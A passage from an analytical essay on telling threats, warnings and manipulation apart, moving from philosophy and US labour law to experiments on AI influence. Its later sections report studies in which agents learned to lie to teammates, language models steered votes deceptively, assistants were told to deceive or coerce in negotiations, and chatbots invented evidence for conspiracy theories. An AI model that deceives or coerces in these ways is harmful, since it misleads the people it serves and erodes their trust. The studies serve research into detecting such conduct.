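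The irresistible desire in Frankfurt's account should produce complete compliance, which a behavioural measure could detect, but complete compliance is poor evidence of such a desire. Everyone might turn back from the bridge because the detour takes five minutes and it isn't worth arguing with a farmer. The strength of the desire also doesn't distinguish a threat from a warning, because a traveller may be as terrified of drowning as of dogs.

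### What the speaker would do anyway

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished threats from warnings by what the speaker would want to do if the target refused. A speaker making a threat commits to doing something they would then prefer not to do, while a speaker giving a warning points out something they would want to do anyway. A shopkeeper who tells a thief that she will call the police is giving a warning in this sense, but she is making a threat if she says she will burn down the shop with both of them inside.

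The distinction matters for strategy because a warning is credible as soon as the target understands the speaker's interests, whereas a threat needs something more to make it credible. It is less useful for judging morality. If the man at the bridge enjoys beating people up, he is only giving a warning in Schelling's sense, though the traveller is no better off. By the same definition, a father who would dread taking his children home from the beach, but tells them he will if they keep fighting, is making a threat.

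In Nozick's fuller analysis, an announcement is a threat only if part of the speaker's reason for deciding on the harm is that it makes the unwanted action worse for the target. Suppose a mountain guide tells a client that if he insists on climbing the ridge, she will go down without him, because she has to be home by dark. She controls what happens and he won't like it, but she is warning him, because she did not choose it to put him off. Control over the harm is therefore not quite enough to make an announcement a threat. If she had plenty of time and said it only to keep him off the ridge, it would be a threat. The client might be equally likely to turn back in both cases.

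### Employers who predict closure

American courts have to draw this line when an employer tells workers that a union would be bad for them. The leading case, *NLRB v. Gissel Packing* (1969), involved several companies. One of them, a wire manufacturer, had told its workers that a union it called strike-happy could cause the plant to close. The union lost the election by seven votes to six. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that protects workers' right to organise, found that the company's statements were a threat of retaliation, not a prediction of economic consequences, and the Supreme Court upheld that finding.

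Under the *Gissel* test, an employer may predict the effects of a union if the prediction rests on objective fact and concerns probable consequences beyond the employer's control. An employer whose main customer has written to say it will leave if there is a strike could probably tell the workers about the letter. An employer who says "vote for the union and I'll move your jobs to Ohio" is making a threat, because moving the jobs is the employer's own choice. An employer who sincerely predicts that a union would ruin the company, but has no evidence, also fails the test. Nozick would ask why the speaker would bring about the harm, whereas a court applying *Gissel* looks first at the evidence for the prediction and at who controls the outcome.

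One exception fits Schelling's distinction better. The Supreme Court also allowed an employer to announce that it had already decided to close the plant if the workers unionised. Closing the plant is within the employer's control, but the employer is reporting a settled plan.

In *Tri-Cast* (1985), the board treated most statements about how a union would affect the relationship between individual workers and their employer as lawful, whatever the evidence for them. An employer could say, for example, that workers would no longer be able to take their problems straight to a manager. The board overruled *Tri-Cast* in 2024 in *Siren Retail*, a case about Starbucks. The NLRB's *Board Restores Prior Standard Governing Employer Statements about Unionization's Impact* explains that such statements now have to pass the *Gissel* test like any other prediction. The board applied the change only to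 future cases, because employers had relied on the old rule. Squire Patton Boggs' *Deja Brew All Over Again* reports that Marvin Kaplan, the only dissenter, argued that this limit made the new rule a comment with no binding force and that *Tri-Cast* was still good law.

Since then the rule has become less secure. In March 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the board's practice of making general rules while deciding individual cases, as Faegre Drinker's *Sixth Circuit Rules Against NLRB's Cemex Decision* (2026) reports. That ruling concerned a different decision, but the board made the *Siren Retail* rule in the same way. Republicans also gained a three-to-one majority on the board in August 2026, when the Senate confirmed a new member. That gives them the three votes the board by tradition needs to overturn an important precedent. The law firm Troutman (2026) expects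 the new majority to reconsider the rules on employers' speech. Its first reversal, in September, instead concerned the leeway workers have for angry outbursts, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*, so *Siren Retail* appears to remain the board's rule for now.

Another Starbucks case shows how much these judgements depend on context. In June 2026 a different appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, reviewed what managers had said during a union campaign at a shop in Sylmar, California. Human Resources Director's *Appeals court backs some union-drive findings against Starbucks, rejects others* (2026) describes three of the remarks:

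- A manager told a worker that his existing tuition and health benefits would be "withheld during the time of negotiations". The court agreed with the board that this was an unlawful threat.
- The board had also objected to a threat to withhold new benefits, which the company had announced in a letter but not yet introduced. The court refused to enforce this finding, because the board had not shown that the increases were part of an established system of pay.
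- Another manager told a worker that "there are other jobs that do offer better pay". The court held that a reasonable employee could take this as a threat to her job, given earlier conversations in which management had criticised the union.

The two rulings on benefits differ in their baseline. Taking away what workers already have makes them worse off than before, while withholding a new benefit does so only if they were already entitled to expect it. The remark about better pay could be friendly careers advice if it came from a colleague. The court judged it by the earlier conversations and by how a reasonable employee could understand it, not by whether it had changed anybody's vote.

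### Looking at the coercer

Anderson argues in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* that philosophers have also paid too much attention to the target of coercion. He sorts Nozick's conditions into those about the coercer and those about the target, and finds that whether an act counts as coercion depends almost entirely on the second group. The coercer only has to make a threat, intend it to change what the target does, and believe that it will. A man with a gun and a child with an obvious water pistol could both meet those conditions. Nozick's account distinguishes them by the fact that the target takes only the man seriously, but it leaves out why the target does so.

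Anderson argues that threats often work because of the coercer's power. Once a target has refused, carrying out a threat usually brings the coercer drawbacks and risks and no further benefit. A rational coercer would therefore not carry it out, and a target who realised this would ignore the threat. But if the coercer can easily do great harm, Anderson argues, the target would be foolish to gamble on the coercer being perfectly rational.

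Bluffs seem to be a problem for this view, since the farmer without dogs has no such power. Anderson replies that a bluffer relies on the power of the people he imitates. Travellers believe the farmer because other farmers do have dogs and have used them. But if too many farmers made empty threats, travellers would stop believing any of them, including those with dogs. A bluffer also makes an enemy who may discover that he is defenceless.

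Anderson argues that coercion need not change what anyone does. Most people would refrain from murder even without a law against it, but he thinks the law still coerces them because it would constrain them if they wanted to kill. Suppose a traveller is certain to take the valley road to visit a friend there, and a farmer with dogs orders them to take it. The order leaves the traveller's action distribution unchanged, so the divergence is zero. Nozick would not count this as coercion unless the dogs became part of the traveller's reason for taking the road. Anderson would count it, because the farmer used power to constrain the traveller's choice and would probably have got his way even if the traveller had wanted to go another way.

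Anderson also wants to identify coercion without first deciding whether it is wrong. A police officer who says "drop the gun or I'll shoot" uses much the same technique as a robber. Anderson argues against the view that the officer's threat isn't coercive because it is justified, pointing out that the state stops private groups from enforcing even good causes by force, and that the natural explanation is that these groups are using coercion. That explanation requires a concept of coercion that covers both good and bad uses. On this view, both women at the bridges coerce the riders, and whether the owner is entitled to do so is a separate question.

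Anderson's account of coercion may be the easiest philosophical account to apply from the outside, because an observer can often find out whether someone has weapons, allies or a record of carrying out threats. These facts are all about the influencer, so the target's behaviour is at most a clue to them. Anderson also admits that power may have no fully precise definition.

### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

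No account of manipulation has been as influential as Nozick's account of coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation groups most theories under three ideas, and each idea has trouble with some familiar examples.

One idea is that manipulation *bypasses reason*. A subliminal advert that made people buy a drink without thinking about it would be a clear case, though such adverts don't work as well as people imagine. But when Irving nags Tonya or makes her feel guilty, she still thinks about what to do, so this standard would exclude most everyday manipulation. Broadening it to cover any influence that isn't rational would include gruesome pictures on cigarette packets and dressing up for a job interview, which few people would call manipulative.

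Another idea is that manipulation is *trickery*. The manipulator gets the target to have a false belief, an inappropriate emotion or a misplaced focus of attention, as Iago does to Othello. This account fits flattery and false guilt well, but not nagging or a threat to sulk, which need not involve tricking anyone.

Supporters of the trickery view also disagree about whose standards decide that a belief or emotion is faulty. Suppose a farmer who believes a bridge is sound tells a traveller that it is out, to keep the traveller away from an orchard, but the bridge in fact collapsed an hour ago. If the influencer's own standards matter, the farmer is manipulating the traveller. If the belief must actually be faulty, the farmer has only tried to manipulate the traveller, because the traveller's new belief is true. An honest farmer would have said the same words with the same effect, so even checking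 whether the bridge is out would not distinguish the two farmers.

The remaining idea is that manipulation is *pressure* too weak to be coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced the drug is the best option but takes it to stay on good terms with him. However, Iago can manipulate Othello by deceiving him, without pressuring him at all. Most philosophers who discuss pressure accept this and claim only that *some* manipulation works that way. The size of a change in behaviour doesn't measure pressure either, since an honest warning can change behaviour as much as pressure can.

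In 1978, Joel Rudinow combined the ideas by defining manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. This definition covers more cases, but does not explain what deception and pressure have in common. Noggle has recently argued that both cause mistakes. Trickery causes a mistaken belief or feeling, and pressure causes people to act against their own better judgement. The doctor's patient is a difficult case for this theory, because someone who values the doctor's goodwill may not be making a mistake by taking the drug.

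Cohen doubts that any definition of manipulation will work. He thinks influence counts as manipulation when it resembles typical cases, in which one person operates another like a machine. The relevant features include exploiting someone's weaknesses, being less than open and having effects that the target doesn't want. None of them is essential, and there is no sharp boundary. If Cohen is right, no test, behavioural or otherwise, could sort every case into manipulative and not manipulative.

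### Influence that ignores the target's reasons

The farmer who is paid a commission to recommend a good inn is a hard case for all these theories, because the advice gives the traveller a sound reason to stay there, contains nothing false and puts no pressure on anyone.

Moti Gorin's definition of manipulation can explain what might be wrong with the paid farmer's recommendation. Gorin defines manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, and he adds that it need not bypass or subvert the target's rationality. If the farmer would have recommended a terrible inn too, the payment determines the recommendation, which matches the traveller's reasons only by luck. Whether influence is manipulative under Gorin's definition therefore depends on what the influencer would have said in other circumstances.

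Michael Klenk argues that manipulators are careless. They use a method of influence without regard to whether it reveals reasons for the target to do what the manipulator wants, but they need not deliberately avoid revealing such reasons. Marcia Baron similarly argues that recklessness can be enough, so long as the person aims to get their way, though they may not be aware of that aim. Kate Manne uses the example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make the relatives feel guilty, and Manne thinks they can be manipulative even though Joan does not consciously intend to cause guilt.

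A program that tries thousands of notifications and keeps those that people open most often may end up with some that would look manipulative if a person had chosen them. If manipulation requires a human-like intention, the program may not be able to manipulate anyone. On Klenk's view, it can if it works without regard for users' reasons. One could also blame designers who took too little care to prevent such results.

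If the language app's company never considered whether its notifications gave people a reason to open the app, it was equally careless towards both users. On Klenk's account, it would then have manipulated the forgetful learner as much as the person trying to quit, even though the notification helped the learner. One could take this surprising result as an objection to Klenk, or conclude that manipulating someone is different from making them worse off.

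Massimo Renzo's definition also allows for manipulation that leads to the right action. He says manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that those efforts fall short. People can fall short by failing to do what they have reason to do, or by doing it for the wrong reason.

Suppose a bridge is out, and a farmer knows that a traveller is too stubborn to listen to a warning. The farmer wants only to keep the traveller safe, and instead remarks, truthfully, that serious walkers always take the valley road. The traveller is vain, so the remark raises the probability of turning back from 0.2 to 0.9. An honest warning would have had the same aim and, if the traveller had listened, the same effect. But the flattery makes the traveller turn back out of vanity rather than because the bridge is out. On Renzo's view, it is manipulative if the farmer meant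 the traveller to act for the wrong reason. He thinks this is a problem even if the farmer has good intentions, because the farmer is still imposing an aim on the traveller instead of leaving them free to choose.

An observer could find out each traveller's reason by telling both that serious walkers had started to prefer the bridge road. Only the vain one would turn round. But, as with the addictive videos, someone would still have to judge that vanity is a bad reason for choosing a road.

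Theories like Gorin's and Renzo's also need an account of what counts as a reason. A traveller who hasn't heard about the flood has an excellent reason to avoid the bridge in one sense, but none in another, because nothing they know counts against crossing. According to the encyclopedia entry, this is the main unanswered question for such theories, which are hard to assess until someone settles it.

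| Account | Facts needed besides what the target does |
|---|---|
| Nozick | What the speaker proposes and why; what the target believes; the target's reason for complying; a baseline |
| Frankfurt | How strongly the target wants to avoid the penalty |
| Schelling | What the speaker would prefer to do if the target refused |
| *Gissel* test | The evidence for the prediction; who controls the outcome |
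| Anderson | The speaker's power over the target and the purpose of using it |
| Bypassing reason | How the influence affected the target's thinking |
| Trickery | Whether the belief or feeling is faulty, and by whose standards |
| Pressure | The cost that the speaker attaches to refusing |
| Gorin | Whether the influence would change if the target's reasons did |
| Klenk | Whether the influencer cared about revealing reasons |
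| Renzo | The reason the target acted on, and whether the influencer meant it to be a bad one |

### Whether manipulation is always wrong

Even if philosophers agreed on a definition, calling something manipulation might not settle whether it was wrong. It would if manipulation were defined as wrongful influence, but Allen Wood argues against definitions of this kind. He thinks people should first identify objective facts about a case and then argue about whether those facts make it wrong.

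Most philosophers think that manipulation is usually wrong but sometimes justified. If Tonya were a terrorist who had hidden a bomb, few people would condemn an interrogator for manipulating her into revealing where it was. The case is harder if Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. He leaves her better off and helps her do what she had chosen, but many people would still feel that he should have found a more honest way if there was one. If they are right, the harm that manipulation does cannot fully explain why it is wrong.

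Cohen goes further and denies that manipulation is even typically bad. He counts as manipulation many of the small ways people put one another at ease, such as soothing someone's insecurities at a party, and thinks social life would be much harder without them. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is never wrong in itself, and that when it is wrong, this is because it infringes some other right the person has. An investigator who accepted this could look for the infringed right instead of for manipulation. But Gibert then needs to find such a right in every clear case of wrongful manipulation. If the farmer wrongs the vain traveller by flattering them away from a missing bridge, it is not obvious which right the farmer infringes.

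## Experiments with simulated and language-model agents

The size of a change in behaviour cannot define manipulation or coercion, but it could still be a useful proxy if large influence usually helps the target or usually harms it. Simulated agents are convenient for checking this because researchers can see each agent's reward and can train agents to be as influential as possible.

### Agents trained to influence one another

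Jaques and colleagues tested their social influence reward in 2018 on small neural networks that played two games in groups of five. Agents in both games earn a point for each apple they collect. In *Cleanup*, apples grow only if some agents clean a river, and an agent cannot collect apples while cleaning. In *Harvest*, apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby, so a group that picks them too quickly soon runs out. An agent can earn more by leaving the cleaning or the restraint to others, but all of them do better if everyone cooperates.

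| Agents | Group's reward in Cleanup | Group's reward in Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learners | 89 | 485 |
| Earlier method that penalises unequal rewards | 275 | 750 |
| Rewarded for influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Rewarded for influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Rewarded for influence, using their own predictions of others | 392 | 588 |

All three kinds of influence-rewarded agents beat ordinary learners in both games, though none beat the earlier method in both. These results use the best settings the researchers found for each kind of agent.

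When Jaques and colleagues trained agents directly to maximise the group's reward in Cleanup, the total was high but some agents never earned anything. They therefore also weighted the totals by how equally the agents shared the reward, and the agents rewarded for influence still scored higher.

One agent in Cleanup gained influence by giving other agents information that could help them. It moved only when it was going after an apple and otherwise stood still, so agents that couldn't see the apples could tell from its movements whether there were any.

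In a simpler test, one agent was shut in a box, and another could either let it out or keep eating from an unlimited supply of apples. Ordinary learners never opened the box, while agents with the influence reward opened it in 88% of runs. Shutting a free agent in a box might also change its behaviour a great deal, but agents could not do this in the game.

Jaques and colleagues accepted that "it may be possible to influence another agent in a non-cooperative way", but argued that this does not apply to influence through messages.

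### The argument about messages

In the message experiment, each agent sends one of a few symbols at every step, and the other agents see it at the next step. The symbols have no meaning at first. Jaques and colleagues give two reasons why a speaker can gain influence only by being useful. First, the listener does not have to act on a message, so it can ignore one that contains nothing valuable. Second, the listener learns how to act only from its own reward in the game, so it will change its plans only if the message helps it earn more reward.

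In Cleanup, the best results came when the part of each agent that chose its messages was rewarded only for influence, not for collecting apples.

As evidence, Jaques and colleagues compared 100 combinations of settings and random starting points. Agents that were more influenced by messages also tended to earn more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This fits the argument but doesn't establish it, since a well-tuned agent might learn both to listen and to collect apples without listening being what helped it collect them. A correlation across whole runs also can't show that each influential message helped its listener.

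### A threat is worth heeding

The games include a beam with which one agent can fine another. An agent loses 1 point when it fires the beam, and the agent it hits loses 50. In a hypothetical case that the rules allow, one agent always sends a certain symbol before fining any agent that takes apples from a particular patch.

A listener who ignores the symbol gains 1 point from an apple and loses 50 from the fine. Even if the speaker fined only one offender in ten, the listener would lose 4 points on average by taking the apple. Keeping away is the better choice whenever the chance of a fine is above one in 50. A listener trained only on its own reward would therefore learn to heed the symbol. Yet it would earn more if the speaker stopped issuing fines, because it could then take the apple and keep the point.

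Both premises of the argument hold here. The listener is free to ignore the message, and it complies because the message contains information that helps it earn more. This shows that the listener does better by heeding the message than by ignoring it, but not that it is better off than if the speaker had left it alone.

Repeated meetings discourage lying but not threats, because an agent that carries out its threats becomes more credible each time. The speaker loses a point whenever it fines another agent, but it may recover those points by collecting the apples that nobody else dares to take.

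### Listeners that have stopped learning

The argument also assumes that the listener can learn from its mistakes. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) tested a case where it can't in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a team of agents to cooperate and share messages about what they observed. They then replaced one member with an agent trained to maximise only its own reward, while the others stayed fixed.

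In two of their tasks, six agents explored a grid and earned points for entering cells that nobody had visited. In the third, sixteen agents had to reach their own destinations without getting in one another's way. The table gives the average reward of the cooperative agents:

| Task | Original team | Selfish agent, unable to send messages | Selfish agent, able to send messages | After the team retrained |
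|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring the whole grid | 67.1 | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| Exploring one side of the grid | 52.9 | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| Reaching destinations | 29.1 | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |

Messages made the selfish agent far more harmful and more than doubled its own reward in every task, for example from 45.5 to 103.7 when exploring the whole grid. To find out what it was sending, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a decoder on the team's messages to reconstruct what each sender had seen. The team's messages were truthful, but the selfish agent's gave a false picture of its surroundings. It had learned to lie without being programmed to, because misleading the others raised its own reward and their losses didn't reduce it.

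Once the cooperative agents could learn again, they recovered most of what they had lost, and the selfish agent then averaged less than it had when it couldn't send messages. This supports Jaques and colleagues, at least for lies told to listeners who keep learning. Lying also brought no advantage when each agent had its own area to explore and didn't compete with the others for the same cells.

The experiment is not an exact test of the influence reward, because the selfish agent was rewarded for exploring or reaching its destination rather than for influence, and the listeners had learned from the whole team's reward. But it shows that being free to ignore messages is of little use to a listener that has learned to trust them and can no longer learn otherwise. *Deception in Social Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) raises a similar concern about a group of methods that includes the influence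 reward. Most research on agents that give one another incentives had assumed that the agents were all alike, which leaves open what happens when one of them competes with the rest.

### Steering votes in games of hidden roles

Language models can also learn to influence other models against those models' interests. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used *One Night Werewolf*, a game in which players talk and then vote on who is secretly the werewolf. One player, the Minion, knows who the werewolf is and wins if the werewolf escapes. The researchers rewarded the Minion for getting the others to vote for an innocent player of its choice.

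All five trained models got better at steering votes, by 2.1% to 28.7%. The werewolf's side also won more often with all five, by 4.1% to 48.0%. The models that improved most at steering votes generally improved most at winning. In Cleanup and Harvest, listeners had earned more as influence increased, but here they lost more often.

Honest players can also do harm when they try to influence others. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues told the players on the innocent side to plan how they would influence the others, without training them to do so. The innocent side's win rate rose from 24% to 33% with the model Qwen2.5-7B but fell from 21% to 12% with Qwen3-4B. When the researchers also told Qwen3-4B to work out the other players' roles, it won 34% of games. They suggest that planning to influence others helps only if the planner's beliefs are reasonably accurate, and otherwise strengthens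 mistaken suspicions.

One remedy is to reward influence only when it moves listeners towards the truth. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this in a game where crew members try to identify an imposter. It rewards a speaker according to how each message changes the crew's beliefs about the real imposter. This requires knowing who the imposter is, which is easy in a game. The method would still reward a speaker who invented evidence against the real imposter.

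### Counting the target's gains and losses

Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) object in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* that KL divergence misses "key details of how the action distribution changes". They consider the influence reward of limited use for encouraging cooperation because it cannot single out changes that affect the other agent's reward.

Their alternative, *value influence*, measures the effect on the target's expected reward. With k for the influencer and j for the target, as before, it is

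$$V^{k\to j}=Q^j(s,a^k,a^{-k})-\sum_{\tilde a^k}p(\tilde a^k\mid s)\,Q^j(s,\tilde a^k,a^{-k})$$

Here Q is the total reward the target can expect from now on, and a⁻ᵏ is the actions of everyone except the influencer at this step. The formula takes the target's expected reward given what the influencer did and subtracts its average over everything the influencer might have done. It has the same structure as the social influence measure, but with rewards in place of probabilities.

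Suppose the patient choosing between medicine and poison has an adviser who speaks half the time, and that recovery is worth 1 and death 0. Advice to take the medicine raises the patient's chance of recovery from 0.5 after silence to 0.9. The average is 0.7, so the advice has a value influence of +0.2. Advice to take the poison lowers the chance to 0.1, and the average is then 0.3, so its value influence is −0.2. The KL divergence is the same for both kinds of advice.

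Value influence can also distinguish the honest warning from the invented danger, because a needless detour leaves the traveller worse off, but it does not separate all the pairs. If a man is going to beat up anyone who crosses the bridge, a traveller gains as much from the man's threat as from a neighbour's warning. Flattering a vain traveller away from a missing bridge also gets a positive score. The measure shows whether the target gained, but not whether the influencer used reasons, tricks or threats. It also requires knowing the target's rewards, which is easy only with simulated agents.

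Zhou and colleagues use the measure to build agents called Reciprocators, which repay others in kind. A Reciprocator keeps a running balance of how much another agent has helped or harmed it, minus how much it has helped or harmed that agent in return. It earns a bonus equal to this balance multiplied by the value influence of its latest action. If the balance is −2 and the Reciprocator takes an action with a value influence of −3, the bonus is +6. It therefore gains from rewarding agents that have helped it and from punishing those that have harmed it.

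They tested Reciprocators in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players who both cooperate lose 1 point each per round, and two who both defect lose 2 each. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other loses 3. An ordinary learner had these average results:

| Ordinary learner's partner | Learner's score | Partner's score |
|---|---|---|
| Another ordinary learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
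| Reciprocator | −1.06 | −1.03 |
| MFOS | −1.88 | −0.65 |

MFOS, an earlier method, practises against many copies of its opponent to find out how to influence what the opponent learns. Both MFOS and the Reciprocator got an ordinary learner to cooperate more, but the Reciprocator shared the benefit almost equally, while MFOS kept most of it. The exploited learner still did slightly better with MFOS than with another ordinary learner.

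Like the social influence measure, value influence gives little credit for habitual actions. In a version of the game played round by round, Zhou and colleagues found that a Reciprocator's cooperation rose and fell. Their explanation is that a partner's value influence drops towards zero once it cooperates predictably. The Reciprocator then has little to reciprocate and begins to exploit the partner, until the partner defects more often and the cycle starts again.

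### Defining influence by its process

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines kinds of influence by how they work. (This Smith is not the one who studied deception detectors.) Persuasion works by supplying information, arguments or framings, deception by supplying false premises, and coercion by threatening and imposing penalties.

A similar approach can distinguish threats from warnings within a single conversation. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) studies negotiations in which claiming too much cancels the deal for both sides. Its grading instructions count a message as a threat if an agent says it will take everything unless it gets a particular item, but not if the agent neutrally warns about the rule. Both messages describe the same harm, and the grader has to judge how the speaker is using it, regardless of how the other agent responds.

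Smith and colleagues define their three categories by process but score them all by the same outcome. In one of their experiments, two AI assistants, each acting for a team lead, try to arrange a meeting between the leads at one of eight possible times. Each lead's preferred time clashes with something important in the other's diary, and exactly one time is acceptable to both. The influencer scores 1 for its own lead's preferred time, 0.5 for an acceptable time, and 0 for a time that clashes with something important in its lead's diary or for no meeting.

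In the comparison group, both assistants had instructions to negotiate honestly. In the other groups, the influencer had instructions to persuade, deceive or coerce. The coercive assistant could file a bad review of the other team lead or report the other assistant for misconduct.

| Influencer's instructions | Influencer's preferred time | Acceptable time | No meeting | Influencer's average score | Other side's average score, at most |
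|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate honestly | 2.7% | 96.8% | 0% | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Persuade | 36.3% | 28.7% | 34.9% | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 16.9% | 13.4% | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 1.8% | 44.7% | 0.54 | 0.01 |

The last column scores the other team lead in the same way. Its values are upper limits, because a time that suits the influencer's side is at best acceptable to the other side.

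Persuasion changed the negotiations substantially, but the influencer's average score stayed the same because the extra wins and extra failures cancelled out. The ranking of the three kinds of influence also depends on the measure. Deception gained the influencer the most, whereas coercion moved the most negotiations away from an acceptable time, at 95 percentage points compared with 80 for deception and 68 for persuasion.

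The figures for coercion are not strictly comparable with the others, because the coercive assistant was not allowed to concede and a configuration mistake ended its negotiations after eight messages instead of twelve. With more time, some of the failed negotiations might have ended in a deal.

The target mattered as much as the method. Three language models played the other assistant, and gave up the influencer's preferred time at very different rates:

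| Influencer's instructions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 1% | 47% | 62% |
| Deceive | 53% | 82% | 84% |
| Coerce | 13% | 79% | 73% |

Persuading GPT-5.4 mini worked more often than deceiving Claude Sonnet 4.6, and coercing Gemma worked almost as often as deceiving it. Someone who knew only that an influencer had succeeded with Gemma about 80% of the time could not tell whether it had used coercion or deception. The rates are still informative when the target is known, since persuasion was the least successful method with all three models.

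The instructions did not produce pure examples of each method. Graders found a false assertion in only 67% of the negotiations where the influencer was allowed to deceive. Smith and colleagues caution that their results measure the effect of telling an agent to use a method, not the effect of the method alone. In separate tests where one agent had to approve another's work, all three kinds of instruction increased approvals on average, and the deception instruction increased them most.

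None of the three instructions asked the influencer to help the other side, and every success gave the other team lead a time that suited them badly, so it is unsurprising that larger shifts went with worse results for the target. The helpful influence was in the comparison group, where in nearly every negotiation the assistants persuaded each other to accept a time that suited both leads. That group is the baseline for the other three, so its own influence counts as zero.

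## Experiments in which people are persuaded honestly and dishonestly

A better test than the negotiations between AI assistants would give the same persuader a helpful task with some people and a harmful one with others, then compare how much the persuader influenced each group. Researchers have nearly done this with chatbots and human volunteers.

### Talking people into and out of conspiracy theories

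In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a chatbot. Each participant chose a theory they were unsure about, such as a faked Moon landing, and rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, so nobody was already convinced either way. They then randomly assigned each person a chatbot that argued either for or against the theory. Participants typically sent four or five messages, then rated their confidence again.

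The first of the four studies used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from which the research organisation FAR.AI had removed almost all the safeguards. The second used the standard GPT-4o. In these two studies, the instructions for both sides allowed the chatbot to make up evidence. The third study also used the standard model, but with instructions to use only accurate arguments. A separate AI program with web access scored the chatbots' factual claims from 0 (false) to 100 (true), and the researchers counted any claim that scored below 40 as false.

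| | Study 1: safeguards removed | Study 2: standard model | Study 3: told to be accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in belief, chatbot arguing for the theory | +13.6 | +11.9 | +4.6 |
| Change in belief, chatbot arguing against it | −12.1 | −12.9 | −11.0 |
| Average accuracy of claims, for / against | 65 / 77 | 68 / 87 | 86 / 90 |
| False claims, for / against | 26.5% / 11.8% | 22.8% / 4.5% | 5.9% / 4.0% |

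In the first two studies, the chatbot moved people about as far towards a conspiracy theory as away from one. The gap was 1.5 points in the first study and 1.0 in the second, neither statistically significant. The effects may still have differed, since the first study's data are compatible with an advantage of up to 4 points for the chatbot promoting the theory, or of up to 1 point for the one arguing against it.

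No group of participants discussed an unrelated topic. But earlier experiments with the same method had found that such a conversation barely changes belief in a conspiracy theory, so the chatbots' arguments probably caused most of the change.

### How close this comes to a matched pair

The two groups' beliefs moved in opposite directions, so they resemble the patients who heard advice to take medicine or poison more than the travellers who heard an honest warning or an invented one. An observer can easily see which way someone's belief moved, but also has to know whether the theory is true to tell whether the chatbot misled them. The fact-checking program rated 91% of the participants' theories as false and 2% as true.

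The chatbots also differed more in the conclusions they argued for than in their honesty. Those arguing against the theories were equally free to invent evidence, and almost one in eight of their claims in the first study was false. The second study provides a clearer contrast in honesty, because the chatbot promoting the theories made false claims five times as often as the one arguing against them.

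A closer pair comes from separate studies in which GPT-4o talked people *out of* a theory. Without safeguards, it lowered their belief by 12.1 points, and 11.8% of its claims were false. With instructions to be accurate, it lowered belief by 11.0 points, and 4.0% of its claims were false. The two effects were not significantly different. Both versions moved people towards conclusions that were mostly true, but the first made false claims about three times as often. Inventing evidence deceives people about the evidence even if the conclusion is true. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers recruited each study's participants separately, and those in the first study were about eleven years older on average.

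Similar averages can also come from different distributions. In the first study, 16% of the people whom the chatbot argued out of a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those it argued into one. Costello and colleagues conclude that the misleading chatbot persuaded many people that their theory might have some merit, while the debunking chatbot persuaded a smaller number to abandon theirs more completely.

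Given these figures, a large shift is a poor sign of manipulation. Suppose a platform hosts 1,000 conversations like these, and the chatbot is misleading people in 100 of them. If the platform flags every shift of at least 40 points, it will flag about 7 of the misleading conversations and 144 of the others. Misleading conversations would make up less than 5% of the flagged group, compared with 10% of all conversations, so the platform would do better to pick conversations at random.

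Treating *small* shifts as suspicious instead would not help much. For any size of shift, the shares of the two groups who moved at least that far differ by at most 12 percentage points. With two groups of equal size, a rule based on a single cut-off could therefore identify the right group at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### What people thought of the chatbot

If the size of the shift doesn't identify the misled people, their opinion of the chatbot might. Perhaps they came away with a vague sense that something was wrong. In fact, participants in the first study preferred the chatbot that promoted conspiracy theories:

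| Rating | Promoting the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of its arguments (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 3.84 |
| New information (1 to 10) | 6.15 | 5.14 |
| Adversarial or collaborative (−2 to 2) | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Rise in trust in AI (on a scale of 1 to 7) | 0.52 | 0.37 |

Participants considered the two chatbots about equally unbiased. The ratings in the second study followed much the same pattern, though the difference in trust was no longer clearly significant.

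Costello and colleagues suggest that this may be because people had chosen theories they found partly credible, so the chatbot that argued against the theory was challenging their judgement while the other was agreeing with them. Conspiracy theories may also contain more surprising information than the official account. Either way, a company that used ratings like these to choose between the two chatbots would pick the misleading one.

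### What people would post

The fourth study used four newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, again with permission to invent evidence. This time the models' behaviour did differ between the two groups, because GPT-5.2 refused almost entirely to promote conspiracy theories. But across the studies and models, there was no consistent sign that people's beliefs moved further towards the truth than away from it.

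This time, the participants also wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share each one. Five language models rated how strongly each post supported or opposed the theory, on a scale with a neutral midpoint. The researchers multiplied each post's distance from the midpoint by the writer's stated likelihood of sharing it. A post 30 points to the conspiracy side of neutral that its writer was 50% likely to share would score 15.

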